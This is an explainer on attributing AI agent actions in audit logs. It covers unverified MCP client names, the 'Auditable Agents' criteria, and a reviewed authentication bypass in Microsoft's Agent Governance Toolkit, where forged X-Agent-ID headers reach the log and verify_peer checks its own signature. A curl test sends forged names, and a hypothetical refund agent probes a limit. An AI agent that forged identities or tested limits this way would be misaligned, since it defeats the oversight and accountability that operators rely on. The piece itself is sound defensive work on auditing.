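# Attributing the actions of AI agents: verified identity and intent records in audit logs

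## What an audit record must establish about an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as deleting a file, sending an email or paying a refund, and other software carries them out. An organisation records these actions in an audit log so that someone can later establish what happened and who was responsible. Responsibility is harder to establish for agents than for most software, because an agent system usually consists of several components that run separately and pass requests to one another. Information about who started a request may be lost before the request reaches the component that acts on it.

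In a hypothetical case, a support employee asks the company's orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to settle a complaint about order 4471. The orchestrator delegates the case to a refund agent, which decides on a $180 refund and makes a tool call, a structured request to run a function outside the model. The call goes to a payments server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling external tools. The server instructs the company's payment provider, which sends the customer the money.

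| Party | Credential it holds | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Support employee | A company login | Nothing |
| Orchestrator | A session from the employee's login, and its own service credential | A debugging trace of prompts, model output and delegations |
| Refund agent | An access token for the payments server | A debugging trace of its reasoning and tool calls |
| Payments server | A different access token, for the payment provider | The company's audit log, with one entry per refund after the provider replies |
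| Payment provider | Its own internal credentials | Its own transaction log, outside the company's control |

The employee is the principal, the person on whose behalf the components act. The refund agent issued the tool call, so it is the call's originating component. The delegation chain runs from the employee through the orchestrator and the refund agent to the payments server.

The two access tokens differ because the protocol requires it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for another service. It also forbids the server to pass on its callers' tokens, so the payments server needs its own token for the provider. The provider therefore has good evidence that the payments server sent the request, but none about the refund agent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if the payments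 server forwarded the agent's token instead, the provider's log could show a different source and identity from the server that sent the request. Only the payments server handles both tokens, so the company has to connect the payment to the agent that requested it there.

### Stating an identity and proving one

The refund agent's request looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
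MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
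       {"name": "refund-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The name `refund-agent` near the bottom is a caller-supplied identity, meaning the sender states it and nobody has checked it. Any program that can reach the server can send the same name. With the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions from the standard, so each request is now independent and carries this name with it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that the protocol does not verify the name, that clients may leave it out, and that implementers should not rely on it for security decisions. The same passage lists logging among the name's intended uses. Logging it helps developers trace faults, but can also lead people to copy it into the "who did it" column of an audit log, as some products do with names of this kind.

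A verified identity is one that the receiver establishes from evidence the sender cannot choose freely. The access token in the second line can provide this evidence. The payments server checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token for use at the payments server, and takes the client's identity from the token rather than from the request body. But a plain access token proves only that the sender holds it. The payments server cannot distinguish requests by someone who stole the token from legitimate ones, or the orchestrator's requests from the refund agent's if the two share a token.

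MCP also lets a caller attach a trace identifier, in a field named `traceparent`, so that developers can link entries that different components wrote about the same run. This is very useful for reconstructing the refund. But the caller writes that value too, so it doesn't prove who made the linked records.

### Debugging traces and audit logs

The orchestrator and the refund agent already produce a lot of text about the refund, but that text is a debugging trace, meant to help a developer find out why a run went wrong. It does little harm if a debugging trace omits the caller, skips some runs to save storage, or disappears after a week. These gaps matter in an audit log, because its reader wasn't there, may not trust the people running the system, and has to reach a verdict.

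Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an audit record must contain enough information for an auditor to decide whether an action broke a rule and who should answer for it. A dashboard of prompts and tool names shows an operator that something happened, but it can lack the approvals, the caller's identity and the protection against editing that an auditor would need.

### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

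Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to give. They write it as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding on whether the action complied with a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record. Each element requires its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

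Suppose the payments server's entry for the refund contains a time, the tool name, the order number (4471), the amount ($180), the client name (`refund-agent`) and the status ("paid").

An audit record must establish what the agent did, a condition the paper calls action recoverability. Action coverage rate is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that left anything in the record, and record fidelity is the average fraction of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. An entry containing only "issue_refund called" gives full coverage of the refund but low fidelity. If reconstructing a refund takes the tool, the order, the amount, the result and the account that received the money, an entry missing only the account has a fidelity of 0.8, but it can't resolve a dispute about where the money went.

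The context matters because the same entry can result from very different sequences of events. If the refund agent had first tried $240, been refused by the payments server, and then tried again with $180, a log of only successful refunds would show one ordinary payment, while the full sequence would look like an agent testing for the limit. Lifecycle phase coverage is the fraction of a run's phases that the record shows, here one in three, and gap burden is the total length of the phases it misses, in steps or in time. Nian and colleagues point out that coverage alone doesn't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Intent records, which a system stores before it acts, serve a similar purpose for single actions.

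Determining whether the refund complied requires a rule that a machine can check against the record. A machine can check "A supervisor must approve refunds over $100" but not "refunds must be fair to the customer." Nian and colleagues consider only checkable rules, which they call structural policies. They measure what fraction of policies the record is sufficient to decide, and how long after a violation the record becomes sufficient to reveal it.

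To establish responsibility, the paper traces the chain from the component that carried out the action back to the principal. For the refund, that chain is the payments server, the refund agent, the orchestrator and the employee. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which the whole chain is preserved, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the unbroken part that starts at the component that acted. Even if we take the client name at face value, the log entry has a depth of two out of four, and the refund counts as zero towards completeness. Adding the employee's name without the orchestrator's would improve neither number, although a manager investigating the refund would surely want to know who the employee was.

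The last condition is that the evidence deserves trust. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection. An ordinary database table belongs here.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: cryptographic hashes chain the entries together, so that changing one breaks the links after it.
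- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

The other measure is how long verification takes. Only two of the earlier approaches the paper surveys offer cryptographic or other tamper-evident protection.

All four levels concern changes made after an entry is written. If the payments server copies `refund-agent` out of the request and signs the entry, the log reaches level 3, but the signature preserves a name that nobody checked. The framework has no separate measure of whether the name was checked. Measuring attribution completeness would expose a false name in a test, where the tester knows the true chain, but an investigator looking at order 4471 has only the log. For attribution, the five conditions should therefore also require the record to show how the writer established each identity.

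The paper defines a system as auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the deployer sets. The other three (detection delay, chain depth and verification time) only describe the audit's quality or the resources it takes. The paper offers no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds, and its authors have not yet measured all five conditions together on one deployed system. They also concede that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough. The list is most useful as a set of separate ways an audit can fail.

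### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Suppose the company requires a supervisor to approve any refund over $100 before payment. The rule covers the $180 refund on order 4471. To check whether the rule was followed, an auditor needs the amount, the approving supervisor, the time of approval and the time of payment. The payments server's entry gives the amount and the time of payment, but no entry records an approval. The log would be the same whether the supervisor approved the refund in a chat message or never heard of it.

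Nian and colleagues give such a check three possible results: comply, violate, and ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires, and let *S* be the steps in the run that could supply them, here the refund call and any approval step. They prove that the result is ⊥ if *F* contains a field that the record doesn't preserve for any step in *S*. This follows because a decision requires the fields preserved across all the steps in *S*, taken together, to include every field in *F*.

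The paper acknowledges that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". In practice, it means the company could log a hundred thousand refunds in this format and still be unable to show that a single one over $100 had approval. The missing field also makes every other rule that uses it undecidable. Say the company has three rules: no refund above $500, supervisor approval above $100, and no supervisor approving more than $1,000 a day. Only the $500 cap is decidable from the existing log. Recording who approved each refund, and when, makes all three decidable.

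The proposition is a little too strict for conditional rules. A $40 refund complies with the approval rule whatever the approval field contains, so the log can show that small refunds complied. It can't show whether the larger refunds did, and those are the ones the rule exists for. The proposition also requires too little, because having the field is necessary but not sufficient. If an approval entry gives a supervisor's name and a time but no order number, the approval could have been for order 4471 or for something else that afternoon.

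The reason a value is absent also matters. A refund with no recorded approval is evidence of a violation if the log reliably records approvals, but not if the log has no field for them. An investigator cannot fill the gap later by any method if the information left no trace elsewhere.

### Evidence about existing systems

Nian and colleagues try to estimate how common these gaps are by scanning six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, with 134 in the scanner's highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool misuse, meaning tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

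These numbers are only indirect evidence about audit logs, because the scanner never looked at one. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a tool that reads source code and configuration files without running the agent. Its 57 rules look for things like unsafe tool inputs, exposed credentials and over-broad MCP permissions. To get from there to auditability, Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs can't produce trustworthy action records. I

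n the refund case that doesn't follow. A payments server might accept any amount the agent sends and still log every amount exactly, while a server with flawless input checks might log nothing.

The count is also unreliable. On its makers' own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 planted or reproduced flaws with six false alarms, a precision of 87%. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on two other projects. Manual checks confirmed none of the scanner's findings in Langflow and three in Aider, and the false alarms included dummy keys in test files. Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but a second scan by Nian and colleagues also suggests a high rate of false alarms. On the assistant OpenClaw, a later version of the scanner raised 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Nian and colleagues call the six-project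 scan a conservative lower bound, which is hard to accept when an unknown share of the raw count is false alarms. The sample is also a poor fit, because Generative Agents simulates human behaviour and MLAgentBench is a research benchmark, so neither has much need for an audit log.

A system can log constantly and still have no audit log. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined the code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found logging in 68 of its 200 files but no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. ZeroClaw has a shared interface for reporting structured events, but those 68 files bypass it and write log messages directly. The project grew from 91 files to 200 over four versions, and the share containing logging code stayed at roughly a third. This is a single project, and Yu was looking for gaps that a proposed set of design patterns would fill.

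## How a caller's claimed identity gets into the log

An unchecked name usually reaches an audit log after a program reads it from a request and stores it in a variable called something like `agent_id`, which the rest of the program uses as if the name had been verified. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a good example to examine in detail because its code is public and a reviewer traced the variable through it.

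### An unchecked header in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as open-source runtime security for AI agents. A developer installs it as an enforcement point, which every tool call must pass before it runs. The toolkit checks each call against the company's policies, limits how often each agent may call tools, and writes an audit entry. Microsoft maintains versions, or ports, in five programming languages.

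flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, a post on a security blog, examines one snapshot of the code. In the Go port, a piece of middleware (code that handles each web request before the application does) reads an HTTP header named `X-Agent-ID` and copies its value into a field named `AgentID`. Nothing on that path authenticates the sender. A request with the header `X-Agent-ID: McLOVIN` therefore produces an audit entry for an agent called McLOVIN.

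If the payments server in the refund example used this middleware, anyone who could reach the server could request a refund as `refund-agent`. The policy engine and the rate limiter read the same field, so the damage would go beyond the log. An intruder could use up the refund agent's call quota, or avoid any limit by inventing a new name for every request.

flyingpenguin found a version of the same fault in all five ports:

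| Port | Where the agent's ID came from | Code for checking another agent's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The `X-Agent-ID` HTTP header | Checked only that the key was 32 bytes long |
| .NET | A required text value, with a constant as the MCP integration's last resort | Signed and verified its own challenge, after comparing two IDs |
| Rust | A text field on the request object | Signed and verified its own challenge |
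| Python | A method parameter | A session authenticator and a message signer |
| TypeScript | The configuration that the application supplied at start-up | Signed and verified its own challenge |

The Go header is the riskier entry point because it comes straight from the network, so the sender controls it unless another layer intervenes. A Python method parameter comes from the application that uses the toolkit, and that application may already have authenticated the caller. But the toolkit can't distinguish a checked name from an unchecked one, and it logs both the same way.

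The .NET port had a further problem in how its MCP integration identified callers. It first looked for three items in the record that ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, keeps about a logged-in caller. If it found none, it took a value from a dictionary attached to the request, which flyingpenguin describes as caller-controlled. If that was empty too, it used the constant `did:mcp:anonymous` for every such caller. The prefix `did` marks a decentralized identifier, a format for IDs that usually have a cryptographic key behind them, but this one had no key.

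A company that never set up ASP.NET authentication could therefore get a full audit log with a single actor in it, and no warning. Anyone who read the log would see the same odd name on every line, so flyingpenguin slightly overstates the problem when it argues that a correct deployment and a misconfigured one would look identical until someone forged a name. But a dashboard that only counted entries and blocked calls would not show the misconfiguration.

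### A check that verified its own signature

The toolkit did contain code for checking identities. In the usual method, called challenge-response, the verifier sends the other party a random number, the other party signs it with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key it already associates with that party's name. An impostor can't produce a valid signature because it doesn't have the private key.

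In Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, a published release of the Rust port, the function `verify_peer` never contacts the other party. It signs 32 random bytes with the key inside the identity object it is given, then checks the signature with the public key from the same object. It also ignores the name it is meant to check. A program could call it to check whether an agent is `payments-server`, pass in the refund agent's identity, and get "true". The file's only test of this function generates a valid identity and confirms that the result is "true", and no test covers an impostor.

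This function didn't cause the false names in the log, because no production code called it. In the Rust port, flyingpenguin counted six security functions and classes that Microsoft had exported and tested separately but only the tests used. They included the session authenticator and the message signer. The other ports had the same gap.

The broken check could still mislead a developer who called it directly. Microsoft's *Tutorial 22*, the guide to the Go port, presents `VerifyPeer` as a way to verify another agent's identity and trust score in one call. Its example runs the function on an identity that the same program generated one line earlier.

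A developer who noticed the problem also could not pass an authenticator to the gateway, because the Rust, Go and .NET constructors, the functions that create the gateway, had no parameter for one. The Rust constructor accepted a configuration, a sanitizer, a rate limiter, an audit destination, a metrics collector and a clock. The Go constructor accepted a rate limiter, a policy engine and an audit log. The developer would have had to authenticate callers in a separate layer in front of the toolkit and make that layer overwrite whatever ID the caller sent.

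### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has since closed at least two of these paths. Its Rust package for MCP servers now accepts a session authenticator, and the package's gateway rejects requests that lack a verified session identity. This change is in Microsoft's *agentmesh-mcp 3.3.0* and remains in *agentmesh-mcp 4.0.0*, which Microsoft's *Crate agentmesh_mcp* (2026) dates to 29 May 2026.

Version 4.0.0 of the .NET package came out on the same day. In its MCP integration, Microsoft now requires an authenticated agent ID by default and no longer trusts the dictionary attached to the request. Developers can still allow `did:mcp:anonymous`, but they have to turn off the requirement explicitly. The migration notes include instructions for restoring the implicit fallback for developers who relied on it, which supports flyingpenguin's account of the older code.

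flyingpenguin had also found the Rust MCP code in two identical copies that Microsoft published separately, so that a patch to one could miss the other. Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0* makes one copy the official version and keeps the other name only as a deprecated pointer to it.

These changes help, but they move part of the problem into the application. In Microsoft's Rust example, the application calls `issue_session` with an agent's name as plain text and receives a token. The gateway can then verify the token, but the name is only as reliable as the checks the application made before requesting it. If the application gives any caller a session under any name, callers can again get made-up names into the log, this time with valid tokens.

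The request in that example still carries its own `agent_id` next to the token. The two match in the example, but the README doesn't cover what happens when they differ, so that case is worth testing for anyone who adopts the gateway. Elsewhere in the toolkit, `EvaluateToolCall` in .NET and `AuditLogger.log` in Rust still accept whatever ID the application passes, without verifying it. That is reasonable for a library, as long as the application's developers know they have to check the ID themselves.

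Microsoft notes that the Rust gateway denies unauthenticated requests before its audit code runs. This keeps false names out of the log, but presumably also means that the log has no record of failed forgeries. An investigator looking for those attempts would need the web server's own logs.

It is unclear whether Microsoft repaired the original `verify_peer`. Microsoft's *trust_support.rs*, a later Rust source file, contains a much better handshake. It issues a challenge that expires after 30 seconds, looks up the other agent's registered public key, and checks the signature against that key. But the signature covers only the challenge, not the trust score and capabilities, which the function also reads from the other agent's reply. A registered agent can therefore prove its identity and give itself a perfect score. The file also has a new function named `verify_peer`, which takes the score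 and capabilities from local records but requires no signature. It marks a peer as verified if the name belongs to a registered agent with a high enough score.

For Go, an issue on the project's GitHub page mentions a migration to HTTP middleware that fails closed, meaning that it rejects any request it can't check. Microsoft has therefore probably changed the header path, but it's unclear which release contains the change and what the new middleware accepts as proof. The state of the Python and TypeScript ports is also unclear. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May, requires all five ports to follow one identity model but doesn't show that any of them does. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Changelog* page for the toolkit was still a placeholder, so users couldn't use it to find out which release had closed which path. The release documents for 4.0.0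 don't mention the review, so they don't show whether it prompted the changes.

### Other names that callers choose

Eunomia, a tool that enforces access policies on MCP servers, takes a similar approach by default. According to Eunomia's *Agent Authentication*, its middleware builds the caller's identity from the `X-Agent-ID`, `X-User-ID` and `User-Agent` headers. For policy decisions, a request with `X-Agent-ID: claude` counts as coming from `agent:claude`. The middleware also copies any key in the `Authorization` header into the caller's attributes, which does not by itself verify the key.

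Developers can replace this step with a stronger one, and Eunomia provides sample code that reads the caller's role and department from a signed token. The sample has two risks. It calls a function named `decode_jwt`, which the developer must write, and that function must verify the token's signature as well as read its contents, because anyone can compose a token with any contents. The sample also falls back to the default headers if the caller sends no token, so an intruder who can't forge a token can avoid the check by leaving it out.

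A server can rely on a header like `X-Agent-ID` if it sits behind a gateway that authenticates every caller, deletes any `X-Agent-ID` header the caller sent, and writes its own. This works only if nobody can reach the server without going through the gateway. However, the server's code and log look the same whether or not the gateway is there.

The client name in an MCP request has the same weakness. Without sessions, a client can also send a different name with every call, and the server has no earlier handshake to compare it with. Even an accurate client name identifies only the software, not which copy of it is running. If the company runs five copies of the refund agent, all five will probably send `refund-agent`, version 1.0. A developer who copies the refund agent's code to build a new agent may also forget to change the name, which would put a false name in the log.

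AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in its cloud, is a more subtle case because it mixes a verified name with a chosen one. A program in AWS often works by assuming a role, a set of permissions that several programs can share. When it does, it supplies a session name. CloudTrail then records an identity like this for each action:

```
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/PaymentsOps/refund-agent
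```

AWS has verified the account number and the role, `PaymentsOps`. By default, the program that assumed the role picked the last part. The orchestrator could assume the same role under the name `refund-agent`, and its actions would look like the refund agent's. Unlike a bare header, this name can be checked against another record. When a program assumes a role, CloudTrail records which identity did so and the ID of the temporary key it received. An investigator can match that key ID to the later actions and find the identity behind them, which the last part of the line alone doesn't reliably show.

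### True names that don't identify the agent

A log can also hold a name that the server properly verified and that still doesn't tell an investigator which agent acted.

Shared service accounts are the most common reason. Suppose the company gives the orchestrator, the refund agent and a nightly reconciliation script one account, `svc-payments`, because that was less work than setting up three. The payments server authenticates the account correctly and logs the refund on order 4471 under `svc-payments`. The entry is accurate, but any of the three could have issued the refund. If one of them starts issuing bad refunds, the company can't revoke its access without stopping the other two.

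An agent that uses a person's token causes a different confusion. If the refund agent logs in with the support employee's credentials, the log shows that the employee paid out $180. The employee did start the case, so the log correctly identifies the source of the agent's authority, but the employee may never have seen the amount. If the employee also issues refunds by hand, those look the same in the log as the agent's. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents without much code, an agent's builder can let it run on the builder's credentials. Logs may then show the builder's account, no matter who was using the agent.

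Microsoft's sample code for the .NET package takes the agent's ID from a claim called `agent_id`. If the caller's credentials don't include that claim, the code uses a general-purpose identifier instead. When a person has logged in, that identifier normally belongs to the person, so the agent field would contain a human's verified ID.

`did:mcp:anonymous` also belongs in this group. It isn't exactly false, because no caller claimed that name. A blank field or "unauthenticated" would have been better, because people may count a placeholder formatted like a real ID as one agent.

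Checking signatures more carefully would catch an intruder who sends the header `refund-agent`, but it would not help with `svc-payments`, where the signature is already valid. Giving each component its own credential would fix that problem.

A server can also verify a caller's identity without checking whether the caller should have access. flyingpenguin describes such a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems. A write-up by Enclave had documented the flaw as CVE-2026-32173. The service checked that each caller's token was valid and meant for that service, but not that the caller belonged to the customer's organisation. Anyone at any company with an account in Entra, Microsoft's login system for businesses, could get a suitable token and connect. A log of those connections could have recorded every caller's name correctly without showing that the callers were outsiders.

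### Why developers build logs this way

Systems log a caller's claimed identity mostly because it is easy. A text parameter called `agent_id` needs no keys, login server or configuration, so a developer can have a toolkit running on a laptop in five minutes. The first example in Microsoft's .NET documentation passes in the fixed text `did:mesh:analyst-001`. That is fine for a demonstration, but developers tend to copy demonstrations into production. While a team is building a system, the only callers are its own programs, so an unchecked name is nearly always right and no errors draw attention to the missing check.

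Library designers also have a good reason to leave authentication to the application, since they can't know how each company logs its agents in. ACGP's *Agent Principal Identity* (2026), part of an early draft standard for governing agents, openly leaves the method of proof undefined. It defines `agent_id` as a stable identifier within whatever domain the deployer sets up and warns that the ID isn't cryptographic proof by itself. It also keeps the ID separate from an optional display label and from the message sender's identifier, so software that follows the draft at least won't confuse the three.

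I think this division of labour is sound when both sides know about it.

The caller may go unchecked if the library's developers expect the application to do the check, while the application's developers assume that a product advertising "zero-trust identity" already does it. According to an issue on the toolkit's GitHub page, developers have to read its source code to work out how to connect most of the toolkit's parts, which makes this misunderstanding more likely.

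Tests didn't reveal the gap because each one covered a single part. The session authenticator's test passes if the authenticator works, and the audit log's test passes if the log stores the name it receives. Both can pass even if no request ever goes through the authenticator. A code review can miss the gap too, if one person reads the security functions and another reads the request handling.

flyingpenguin also blames commercial pressure. In December 2025 the security organisation OWASP published a list of ten main risks for agents, including identity and privilege abuse, and buyers now ask vendors how they deal with each. This is a guess about motives, though the documentation fits it. Microsoft's .NET README has a table that claims coverage of all ten risks, and for identity abuse it lists identifiers, trust scores and reduced privileges. Such a table shows which features exist, and a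 buyer can't tell from it whether a request has to pass through them.

### Why a wrong name can mislead more than a gap

If the log doesn't name who issued the refund on order 4471, an investigator knows to look for other evidence, such as access tokens, network addresses and the agents' debugging traces. An investigator who sees a name in the "who did it" column may assume that somebody has already established who issued the refund.

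How strongly the name identifies the caller depends on who might have lied. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the refund agent or an intruder sent the request. If any intruder would have used the refund agent's name, the log would show `refund-agent` in either case, and the odds stay even. If only one intruder in ten would have used it, the same entry raises the odds to ten to one in favour of the refund agent. The investigator doesn't know this fraction, and it is likely to be highest for intruders who know the system well. The name is therefore less reliable after a deliberate attack, when investigators need it, than in routine operation.

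Other records can seem to confirm the error. In the Go port, the audit log, the rate limiter and the policy engine all took the name from the same header. An investigator who compared the three would find that they agreed, but they would amount to only one piece of evidence, because all three would repeat what the intruder wrote in that header. The hash chain doesn't help either, because according to Microsoft, the Go port hashes whatever agent ID the entry contains.

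A wrong name in the log also leads the company to fix the wrong thing. It might shut down the refund agent, revoke its token and spend a week studying its prompts while the intruder can still get in.

Unchecked names are worth keeping if the log marks them as unchecked. Even a forged name can be a clue, for instance if it also appears in the intruder's requests elsewhere.

### Testing a system with a made-up name

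A company can check its own log for this fault fairly quickly. flyingpenguin recommends first searching the code for every path by which an agent's ID enters the system from caller input, then confirming whether anything verifies the caller before the ID reaches the log. The paths to check are HTTP headers, request body fields, method parameters, start-up configuration, fallback values, and messages from queues, where one component may have copied a name from another.

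Then send a request without credentials, under a name that doesn't exist, and read the log. This should be a test copy of the company's own system, and the tool should be one that changes nothing. It helps to put a different invented name in each field, because the log then reveals which field it copied. For the payments server, the request could be:

```
curl -X POST https://payments.staging.example/mcp \
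  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -H "Accept: application/json, text/event-stream" \
  -H "MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28" \
  -H "Mcp-Method: tools/call" \
  -H "Mcp-Name: get_refund_status" \
  -H "X-Agent-ID: zz-header-7f3a" \
  -H "User-Agent: zz-useragent-7f3a" \
  -d '{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
       "params": {
         "name": "get_refund_status",
         "arguments": {"order": "4471"},
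         "_meta": {
           "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
           "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
           "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
             {"name": "zz-client-7f3a", "version": "0"}}}}'
```

Searching every log for `7f3a` shows where the names ended up.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The server rejects the request, and no invented name appears as the actor | This path is closed to callers without credentials |
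| The tool runs, and the log names `zz-header-7f3a` or another invented name as the actor | The log copies that field without checking it |
| The tool runs, and the log names a constant such as `did:mcp:anonymous` | A fallback is hiding the lack of authentication |
| The tool runs, and the log names a gateway or service account | Some layer is lending its own identity to unknown callers |

A rejection is a good result, but it doesn't show that the log records the right name for callers with credentials. To check this, the tester should send a request with the orchestrator's valid token and `refund-agent` in every name field. The log should record the orchestrator as the caller, or the server should refuse the request because the names conflict. If the log records the refund agent, any component with a token can pose as any other.

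To find shared accounts, the tester can have each component make one harmless call with its usual credentials and compare the log entries. If the orchestrator's entry and the refund agent's differ only in a name that the caller supplied, the log can't reliably show which of them made a call. If the system relies on a gateway to clean up headers, the tester should also send the made-up names directly to the server behind it, since an intruder inside the network would do the same.

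## Giving each component an identity it cannot choose

The payments server should store two names instead of one. It should identify who acted by the name in a credential it has checked, and keep the name the caller sent in a separate field marked as unverified. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how to get the verified name. WIMSE stands for Workload Identity in Multi System Environments, and a workload is a running program that needs its own identity, such as an AI agent. The receiving program validates the caller's credential, reads the identifier from it, and can then use that identifier for access decisions and log entries.

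At present, the entry for order 4471 looks roughly like this:

```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11Z", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180, "status": "paid",
 "agent": "refund-agent"}
```

With the change, it becomes:

```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11Z", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180, "status": "paid",
 "actor": {
   "id": "spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent",
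   "method": "mutual-tls",
   "credential_id": "5b19c4e07a"},
 "unverified": {"client_name": "refund-agent"}}
```

The `method` field records how the server established the identity, and `credential_id` lets an investigator look up when the company issued the credential. A mismatch between the verified name and the name the caller gave would be a good reason for an alert. If a caller has no valid credential, the server should refuse the request and log the attempt with an empty `actor` field.

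The server has to check credentials against keys that an administrator configured in advance. Campbell and colleagues warn that a server that looks up the keys through the credential would accept credentials from anyone able to run an issuer. Microsoft's `verify_peer` had a similar flaw, because it took the signing key and the checking key from the same object. The draft also requires each credential to carry exactly one identifier, so that the server never has to choose which one to log.

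### Letting the platform vouch for a component

A component needs some way to get its first credential. If a developer puts a password in the refund agent's configuration, anyone who copies the file can pose as the refund agent. Platform attestation avoids this by having the computer that runs the component identify it. The most widely known system is SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and proving those names, with its reference software, SPIRE. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server and a background program, or daemon, on every machine. (SPIRE calls the daemon an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) For the refund agent, the process would go like this:

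1. An administrator registers the name `spiffe://shop.example/payments/refund-agent` with the SPIRE server, along with the properties a process must have to receive it.
2. The daemon proves to the server which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, it can present an identity document from AWS, which the server checks with AWS.
3. The server sends the daemon the registrations that apply to that machine and signs certificates for them. The daemon caches these.
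4. The refund agent asks the daemon for its identity through a local socket, without sending a name or a password.
5. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the operating system, then looks up properties such as its user account and its Kubernetes service account. (Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines, and a service account is an identity it assigns to them.)
6. If these match the registration, the daemon gives the refund agent a certificate and a private key.

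*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the interface in step 4 is unauthenticated by design, so the daemon must run on the same machine as the programs it identifies. The properties can be quite specific. In an example from Vega's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020), a payments service gets its name only if it runs in the right network security group and Kubernetes namespace, under the right service account, and from the right container image.

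AWS therefore identifies the machine, the operating system and Kubernetes identify the process, and the SPIRE server links those facts to the name. An attacker who controls any of these can get false names into the log. Vega warns that an attacker who broke into the server's database could register their own programs or add their own keys to the trusted set.

A thief who copies the refund agent's private key can act as the refund agent until the certificate expires, by default after an hour. The log would attribute every call the thief makes to the refund agent. Shutting down the refund agent doesn't end this period because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, existing credentials keep working until they expire unless receivers reject them sooner. Short certificate lifetimes help less if the thief can still run code inside the refund agent's process, since the daemon will keep issuing new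 certificates to that process.

The company also has to run the SPIRE server, its database and a daemon on every machine, and keep the registrations up to date. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a competing identity protocol, argues that this is too much infrastructure for many agent systems and that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. The infrastructure objection is fair, but I think the objection about delay is weaker, because SPIRE's daemon normally has the certificate ready before the program requests it. Delay matters mainly if every new agent needs a new registration. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production together with WIMSE and OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens.

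A company whose agents all run on Kubernetes in one cloud may not need SPIRE. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends giving every agent and every class of tool server its own service account and linking each account to the cloud provider's identity system. The provider's audit log can then record which service account took each action in the cloud, and there are no long-lived keys to steal.

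Attestation is less useful between companies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure where a program runs. The payment provider can't inspect the company's machines, so even if it accepted certificates from the company's SPIRE server, it would be trusting the company to identify correctly which agent made a request.

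### Mutual TLS

The refund agent can use mutual TLS to show its certificate to the payments server. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also sends a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The payments server checks the certificate and the signature, reads the name from the certificate, and attributes every request on the connection to that name.

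Campbell and colleagues note that a valid certificate from the company's own issuer shows only that the caller belongs to the company's trust domain, the set of programs that the issuer certifies. The orchestrator has a valid certificate too, so checking validity isn't enough to attribute the refund. The server also has to read and record the caller's specific identifier.

Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of a single connection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that gateways, proxies and load balancers often end the caller's TLS connection and open a new one. If the company puts a gateway in front of the payments server, the server sees the gateway's certificate on every refund. Its log would then name the gateway instead of the agent that requested the refund. To record the agent's identity, the company can write the audit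 log at the gateway, where the agent's connection ends, or have the agent sign each request.

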